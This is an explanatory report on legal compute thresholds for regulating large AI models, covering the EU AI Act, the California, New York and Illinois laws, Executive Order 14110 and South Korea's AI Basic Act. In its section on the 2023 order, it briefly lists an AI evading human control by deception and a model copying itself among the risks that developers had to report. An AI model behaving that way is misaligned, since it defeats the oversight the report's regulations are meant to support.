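# Which large AI systems to regulate, and when: legal thresholds, their scope, and the technical advice behind them

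## Which AI systems count as large, and how a legal threshold works

Laws on advanced AI seldom cover every AI system. Spam filters, chess programs and models that write working software are all AI, but few lawmakers want the same duties for all of them. A legal threshold names a quantity, such as the amount of computation that went into a model or the yearly revenue of its developer, and places extra duties on anyone above a stated value. Regulators in other fields have long used thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gives two American examples. Banks come under heightened supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law.

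Lawmakers have mostly based AI thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as much.

### From training to operations

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure that turns one text into another. Before training, its output is useless. In pre-training, the developer's computers run an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning continues this process with a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts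 tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. During inference, the finished model computes a reply to a user's prompt, and its parameters stay fixed.

Training an AI system consists of additions and multiplications. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which chip makers use for the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

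*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training in the early 2020s. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips do not run at their theoretical peak for a whole training run.

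A single reply to a user takes very little compute compared with training. But a popular model generates so many replies that its inference compute can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. None of that inference compute counts toward the European or American thresholds.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can calculate the total number of operations its chips performed by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that peak they reached. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, gives the example of an image generator in its guidelines for developers. The generator took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, each with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. The chips averaged half that speed, so the total is about 10^23 operations.

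Outsiders rarely see chip records. For them there is a rule of thumb that needs only two facts about a model, both of which developers sometimes publish:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

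Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European line and well under half of the American one.

The formula is written for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many developers now build sparse models, which activate only a small part of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. For example, a hypothetical model might have one trillion parameters, activate 50 billion per token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute would be 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. Using all one trillion parameters in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high.

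For a model near a compute threshold, the definition of "training" can matter more than the arithmetic. The European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic training data (text written by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. Nor does the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. This exclusion favors smaller models, which can gain ability from a parent without having its training compute added to their total.

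The American state laws likewise add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Heim and Koessler advised against this. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the pre-training compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to measure the compute each time. Heim and Koessler's figures date from 2024, before developers put much larger amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

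The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth below the European threshold of 10^25, when it had used slightly more than the threshold.

### Compute, capability, company and use

A law can define which AI systems it covers by training compute, by what a model can do, by the size of the company, or by how people use the system. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the criterion that fits the purpose of the rule. They also recommend considering how early each criterion can be determined, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

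Training compute does well on all of these. The developer measures it, and has a fair estimate before training starts because it must budget for the chips. A company that rents out the chips can see how much a customer used, and Heim and Koessler argue that the company could confirm the developer's figure without exposing trade secrets. Because an estimate is available before training, legal duties can start early. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, and *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, notes that this notification can be due before training is complete.

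Capability is closer to what lawmakers worry about. If they fear that a model will help people break into computer systems, the obvious measure is how well it finds flaws in software. The developer, an outside evaluator or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can run the tests. But the results come after training at the earliest, which is too late for any rule about, say, the choice of training data, and they come before release only if somebody tests in time. Developers and governments also have not yet agreed on which tests to trust.

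Company size is the easiest criterion to establish, because revenue, spending and staff numbers are in the company's books before any training begins, and auditors can check them. But it is a poor test of risk. Bommasani and colleagues caution that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a generic size rule could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

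American lawmakers have mostly used company size as a second condition that decides which developers of frontier models carry heavier duties. In California, these duties start at $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same figure, as does the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risk, combines revenue with spending on AI development, both over 36 months. One of its two sponsors is now reworking it, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). All four texts share a gap, because a new laboratory with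 billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales would be a frontier developer but not a large one, however strong its model.

Use can mean how many people rely on a system or what they rely on it for. The company that runs the system can count its users, but only after release. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The kind of use matters too, since a model that screens job applicants affects people's lives more than one that drafts birthday messages. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, may not know who uses them or for what. Someone else then has to monitor the market, or the users have to declare themselves. As an example of self-declaration failing, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for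 themselves whether they were covered, and noncompliance was widespread.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Training compute is a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. A rule based on it can be over-inclusive, catching systems that pose little of the risk it is meant to address, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do pose that risk. Lowering the threshold causes more of the first error, and raising it causes more of the second. No threshold eliminates both, because risk rises gradually and a threshold draws the line at a single point. Heim and Koessler add that the risk of models at any given level of compute is highly uncertain, so lawmakers cannot be sure which error they are making.

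How much over-inclusion matters depends on what the law requires of the developers it covers. A small developer that crosses California's 10^26 threshold must publish some basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, so catching a harmless model wastes little effort. Over-inclusion would do more harm under the Senate bill summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, which uses the same number. A developer could not release a covered model without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and violations would cost $1 million a day.

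This is the main argument for using compute only as a first filter, a position that Heim and Koessler share with Bommasani and colleagues. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A harmless model caught by the threshold would pass the tests and avoid the costly duties, but the scheme would miss a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. When the California group asked for comments on its draft, some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection of them, though all acknowledged significant flaws.

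A threshold that suits today's models will also become outdated as training compute grows. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and tenfold is the difference between the European and American thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's commentary, reports that only a handful of models were above 10^26 at the time of writing and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

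It is less obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. One reason to lower it is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Reasons to raise it include cheaper computing, which brings smaller companies over the threshold, and any evidence that the models already covered are harmless. The bill in the US House of Representatives would let the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore correct a threshold that covers too many models, but if it covered too few, Congress would have to pass another law.

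### Fixed lines and presumptions

California, New York and Illinois use a fixed threshold. A general model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer can dispute only the count. This rule is easy to administer and plan around, but it can't be adjusted for an unusual case. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Under the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, it must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

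The EU's threshold instead creates a presumption that a developer can contest. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models may cause. The developer may contest this when it notifies the Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties for such models stop applying when it informs the developer. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the developer cannot delay them by contesting the presumption.

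The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation lets it cover models that the threshold wrongly leaves out, while rebuttal deals with those it wrongly includes. This requires EU officials who can judge such arguments, and a developer just under the threshold cannot be certain that its model will not be designated.

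The Commission uses an even looser test to decide which models count as general-purpose. It treats more than 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model qualifies. A model above that number may still be too narrow to qualify, and some models below it may be included.

Both types of threshold need a start date, and developers have until then to prepare. California gave them three months. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it starts on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Illinois law takes effect in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The second stage covers written safety plans and outside audits, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays until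 2028. In the EU, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Main compute lines in European and American law and bills, December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Other conditions | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 (indication only) | Generates language, images or video | Duties since 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
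| EU, AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 (rebuttable) | Commission can designate models below the line | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
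| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed; starts 1 January 2027, safety plans and audits 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending; top tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | House bill, under revision | Lau and colleagues |
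| United States, S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | No release without compliance with a federal evaluation programme | Senate bill | Legisletter |

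## The first American threshold: the 2023 executive order, and South Korea's version

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Section 4.2 required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training very large models, and set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. This was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

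### What companies had to report

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order, published in the government's official journal (Federal Register, 2023), defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition even if safeguards stopped users from reaching these abilities.

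Nobody can apply such a definition to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore gave Commerce numbers to use until the department wrote its own technical conditions. Reports were due for:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
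- any computing cluster in a single data centre with internal networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

The order also counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format. The cluster threshold, unlike the other two, is a speed. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical peak would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

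Anyone who acquired, built or owned such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Model developers had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government published guidance on these tests, the reports had to include whatever the company had already found about biological weapons, software flaws, manipulation of real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

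Section 4.2 neither required companies to run any of these tests nor let Commerce block a release. Heim and Koessler thought the reports would push companies to test anyway, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence. One provision allows the government to demand information from companies to study what the country's industry can do. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. The government therefore needed to know whether the best models would be available to them, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.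 The Act is an indirect basis for a safety rule, but it suited this one, which only asked for information.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's size threshold. The president relied on emergency powers over international commerce for this part of the order.

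The bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Under a rule it proposed in September 2024, companies would have notified the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 planned for the next six months, then answered detailed questions within 30 days. The rule would also have raised the networking condition for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, and estimated the total work for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year.

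### Where 10^26 came from

There is little public information on why the White House chose this number. Neither the order nor the proposed rule gives a reason.

The 10^26 figure had appeared in print by July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for government oversight of the most capable models. In an appendix, they considered how to define, before training, which models might turn out to be dangerous. One simple option was to cover every general model above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26. They liked that such a threshold is objective, that developers can apply it in advance, and that anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. But they wrote that they had no definite recommendation, and gave no calculation that leads to 10^26 in particular.

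Anderljung and colleagues also expected the threshold to become outdated as algorithms improved, and they suggested lowering it by a formula as new models score higher on standard tests. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard intended to rise so that it only ever covers a few systems. The order did not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, and directed the Commerce Department to update its conditions as needed.

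RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, had some part in drafting the order, but accounts differ on how much. Its president, Jason Matheny, had urged the use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters and training runs, which is close to what Section 4.2 does. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, cited reporting by *Politico* that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, above all for Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), testimony that a senior RAND official gave to Congress six weeks before the order. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order, which he saw as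 a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies. Neither he nor, in his account, the spokesperson explained the threshold number.

The 10^26 threshold was just above the models of the time. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a news story of September 2024, reported that the people who wrote such rules called them an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26 as of July 2024. They placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models estimated to be in that range. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

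Reaching the threshold was also expensive. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated the cost of a run of 10^26 operations on the H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip. He assumed that each chip performs at most 2,000 trillion operations per second and reaches 40% of that in practice. The run would then take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which raised the estimate to $104 million. He thought very few companies had spent that much on a single run, while many had spent the $10 million needed for 10^25.

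There is a reasonable case for a threshold just above the frontier, whether or not the drafters had it in mind. Heim and Koessler argued that models larger than any before are the most important ones to cover, because their abilities are the hardest to predict. The drawback is that a dangerous model at or below the current frontier goes unreported. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had the opposite concern, asking in a podcast that KSL quoted: what if 10^26 is the size of model "you need to, like, cure cancer?" The order would have required the developer to file reports about that model, but would not have prevented its use for that purpose.

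### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler published their defence of compute thresholds while the order was in force. They start from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. More compute means lower loss, which tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, partly because people can misuse it for more things and partly because more people come to depend on it.

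So compute is connected to risk through a chain of three correlations, and Heim and Koessler concede that all of them are loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Abilities sometimes appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. And the harm a capable model does depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. (Later developments have loosened the chain further, as the section on DeepSeek and reasoning models describes.)

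They still argue for using compute, largely on practical grounds, because it is easy to measure and hard to manipulate. A developer might adjust a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable, but using less training compute with the same algorithms produces a weaker model.

An estimate before training is especially important for security. If a model turns out to be dangerous, it is too late to start protecting it from theft once training has finished, so the developer needs to know beforehand that it should secure the model.

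Compute also rises with cost, so the 10^26 threshold spares start-ups and university departments that cannot raise tens of millions of dollars for one training run. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million in 2031.

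The order's biological threshold never offered this protection. On Clark's figures, 10^23 operations cost roughly $100,000, which many laboratories can afford. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology at all. Specialised tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and the quality of their data matters much more. Little research has tested whether scaling laws hold for them. By July 2024 one model was estimated to have crossed the biological threshold and none the order's other threshold, which was higher and better founded.

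Because compute is only loosely linked to risk, Heim and Koessler also want it to be only a first filter. The cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing the threshold should therefore trigger scrutiny but generally not determine which safeguards a model needs. They allow an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting the weights, provided that the developer can drop them once the model has proved harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats polluted sites similarly. A concentration of contaminants above a set level leads to a full risk assessment, which guides what happens next.

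They also did not want compute to determine whether most AI rules apply to a model. A small model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still infringe copyright.

They judged the executive order a sound use of a compute threshold by this standard, since it mainly required reports. But Section 4.2 contained only the first half of their scheme. It would bring a worrying test result to the government's attention but had no rule for what the developer or the government should do next.

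### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He needed no vote in Congress either. Two RAND researchers had warned of this in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

The quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal, and the order behind it was no longer in force. The government lost its ongoing right to six months' notice of the largest training runs, the results of companies' own safety tests, and a list of the country's biggest AI clusters. No federal statute has replaced these reporting duties. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later president could use it to restore them by executive order.

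The general threshold had little effect before the duty to report ended. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, would be expected to pass 10^26 in about the spring of 2025, a few months after the duty ended.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of a model's hacking ability, rather than its training compute, determines whether it is covered. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline, which would leave gaps that a mandatory compute rule does not have.

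The number 10^26 outlived the order. California, New York and Illinois wrote it into their laws, and South Korea put it into a decree.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers much more than frontier models. It also requires labels for AI-generated content and sets duties for AI in sensitive fields such as health care. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the threshold for these duties to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without going back to the legislature.

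Under the decree, a system counts as high-performance AI only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology of its time
- its risks could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

The American order required only the first of these. The second lets older models drop out of scope as the frontier advances, without a change to the numerical threshold. The third is harder to defend because someone must conclude that a system is seriously risky before its developer has a duty to find out how risky it is. Heim and Koessler recommended the opposite sequence.

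When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. The law firm Crowell & Moring has since reported a handful of models above 10^26, so whether the Korean rule ever applies to anyone may depend on the other two conditions.

The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so the first fine could come in late January 2027 at the earliest. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

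## The European Union's threshold for systemic risk

The European Union can impose far larger fines than South Korea. A developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million.

The rules require every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

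### The duties of every general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is hard to apply, and officials decided they could not precisely list the abilities a model needs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead use 10^23 training operations as an indicator. This is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb from the first section, such a model reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more tokens than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

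The Commission first proposed a lower number, but raised it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. A program that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather is too narrow to count, even if its developer used 10^24 operations.

The developer of a general-purpose model must:

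- keep technical documentation on its design, training, data and energy use, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

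These duties apply once the model is on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Offering the model as a download, through a paid API or as a chatbot on a website counts as putting it on the market. Internal use also counts if the developer needs the model to provide a product or service, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. An American developer can also be responsible for a model that a customer builds into a product and sells in the EU, unless the developer has clearly ruled out distribution there.

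Developers of open-source models need not write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. A licence does not qualify for this exemption if it forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users. Models that pose systemic risk are also excluded. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains this exclusion on the grounds that people can more easily remove a model's safeguards once anyone can download it, so its developer may have to deal with the risks before release.

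### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the amended law, gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which means matching or exceeding the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

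A developer must estimate the total number of training operations before its large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts at once. If it is below, the developer must keep counting for as long as the model exists, because the Commission treats the developer's later work on the model as part of the same model's life. For example, if a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and a year later adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. It reports the total to two significant digits and explains the calculation.

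To rebut the presumption under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the architecture and the training data. Developers can't rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are how its developer meets the duty to reduce it. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

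The rebuttal also partly corrects for the threshold's age, because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability and considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 would have had a weak case in 2023, when the largest known model had used about 5 × 10^25, but has a better one now that the frontier is many times higher. Each developer in that position still has to make the case separately.

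### Designation on other grounds

To designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the model's number of parameters, training data, kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, number of users, and access to tools (other software it can operate). A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

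When the Commission designates a model, the developer's extra duties begin once the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can request a reassessment, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the request fails, the developer must wait another six months before trying again. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the developer can be fined for failing to notify the Commission.

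The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would let outsiders compare their own estimates of the law's scope with the official one.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies train a finished model further for their own purposes. Under the Act's preamble, this can create a new model, but the Act does not specify how much further training that takes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the developer of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

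Take a bank that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of its own documents. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the original, so the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25. The bank's fine-tuning, if it adjusts all the parameters, comes to:

6 × 405 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^22

That is about 0.06% of the original, so the bank has no duties as a developer. To reach the limit, it would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens and spend about $13 million at the prices in Jack Clark's estimate. It would then have to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for a model with systemic risk, since the Commission presumes that a heavily modified version of such a model is also highly capable. Its documentation would only need to cover the changes.

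Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the bank did not know the figure and could not estimate it, its limit would be a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about a quarter of the limit that would apply if the figure were known, so a developer that withholds it can make the rule stricter for its customers.

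The Commission concedes that few modifications today use a third of the original model's training compute, but expects the rule to matter more as companies use more compute to modify models. The rule is a weak test of danger, because removing the safeguards from an open model can take very little compute. The Commission treats the one-third rule as only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still act against a dangerous modification that used less. But its answers to common questions describe the rule as if it were the whole test, and a company reading them could reasonably conclude that staying below a third exempts it from the obligations.

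### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service, lists the chapter among their changes to the proposal.

Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, then called foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed this and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators compromised that December, agreeing on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable.

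It is less clear how the negotiators settled on 10^25. In its questions and answers, the Commission says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models and that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, but it gives no calculation for the number. The threshold did fit its purpose at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found four models above 10^25 in the data for 2023. The threshold was just below the best models of that year, so unlike the American one, it covered existing models from the start.

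In the preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the legislators call the number an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology and be supplemented with tests of capability.

### How many models are above it

The most detailed public count of models above the 10^25 threshold comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Its list runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 such models from 12 developers. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below the threshold but could not rule them out.

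These figures are rough because many developers publish too little to calculate their models' training compute directly. Epoch AI often has to work backwards from a model's test scores to the compute that probably produced them. When it tried this on models whose compute is known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Nine of the 33 models have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so errors of this size could easily change the count. They also make it hard for the Commission to catch a developer near the threshold that fails to notify, unless it can get the company's own records.

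Kumar and Manning forecast how the number will grow. They first project that the world's total AI compute will increase about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the historical trend of 6.3 and another researcher's forecast of 3.4, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They then assume that 40% of the total goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They run this simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

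| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first number in each cell is the middle result of the simulations, and 90% of the results fell within the range in brackets. The first two columns of counts are running totals, while the last covers only the models released in that year.

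The method does reasonably well on past data. For 2020 to 2023, its ranges include every count Kumar and Manning checked. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 also falls between their middle figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. This is not an independent check, because their figures also use Epoch AI's data.

The number of models covered by the Act will also differ from the forecast, because some of the forecast models will never reach the European market, while companies that modify models could add to the total. Kumar and Manning also warn that their database includes only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so their middle figures are more likely to be too low than too high. This matters more as the 10^25 threshold falls further behind the frontier, because models far from the frontier are less likely to be notable.

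Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for 10^26. It projects 61 models above that level by 2030 if investment stalls, 235 if past trends continue, and 528 if AI attracts far more money and more companies compete at the frontier.

### Whether to raise it

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which amends the details of a law and which Parliament or the Council can block. This is much faster than passing a new law.

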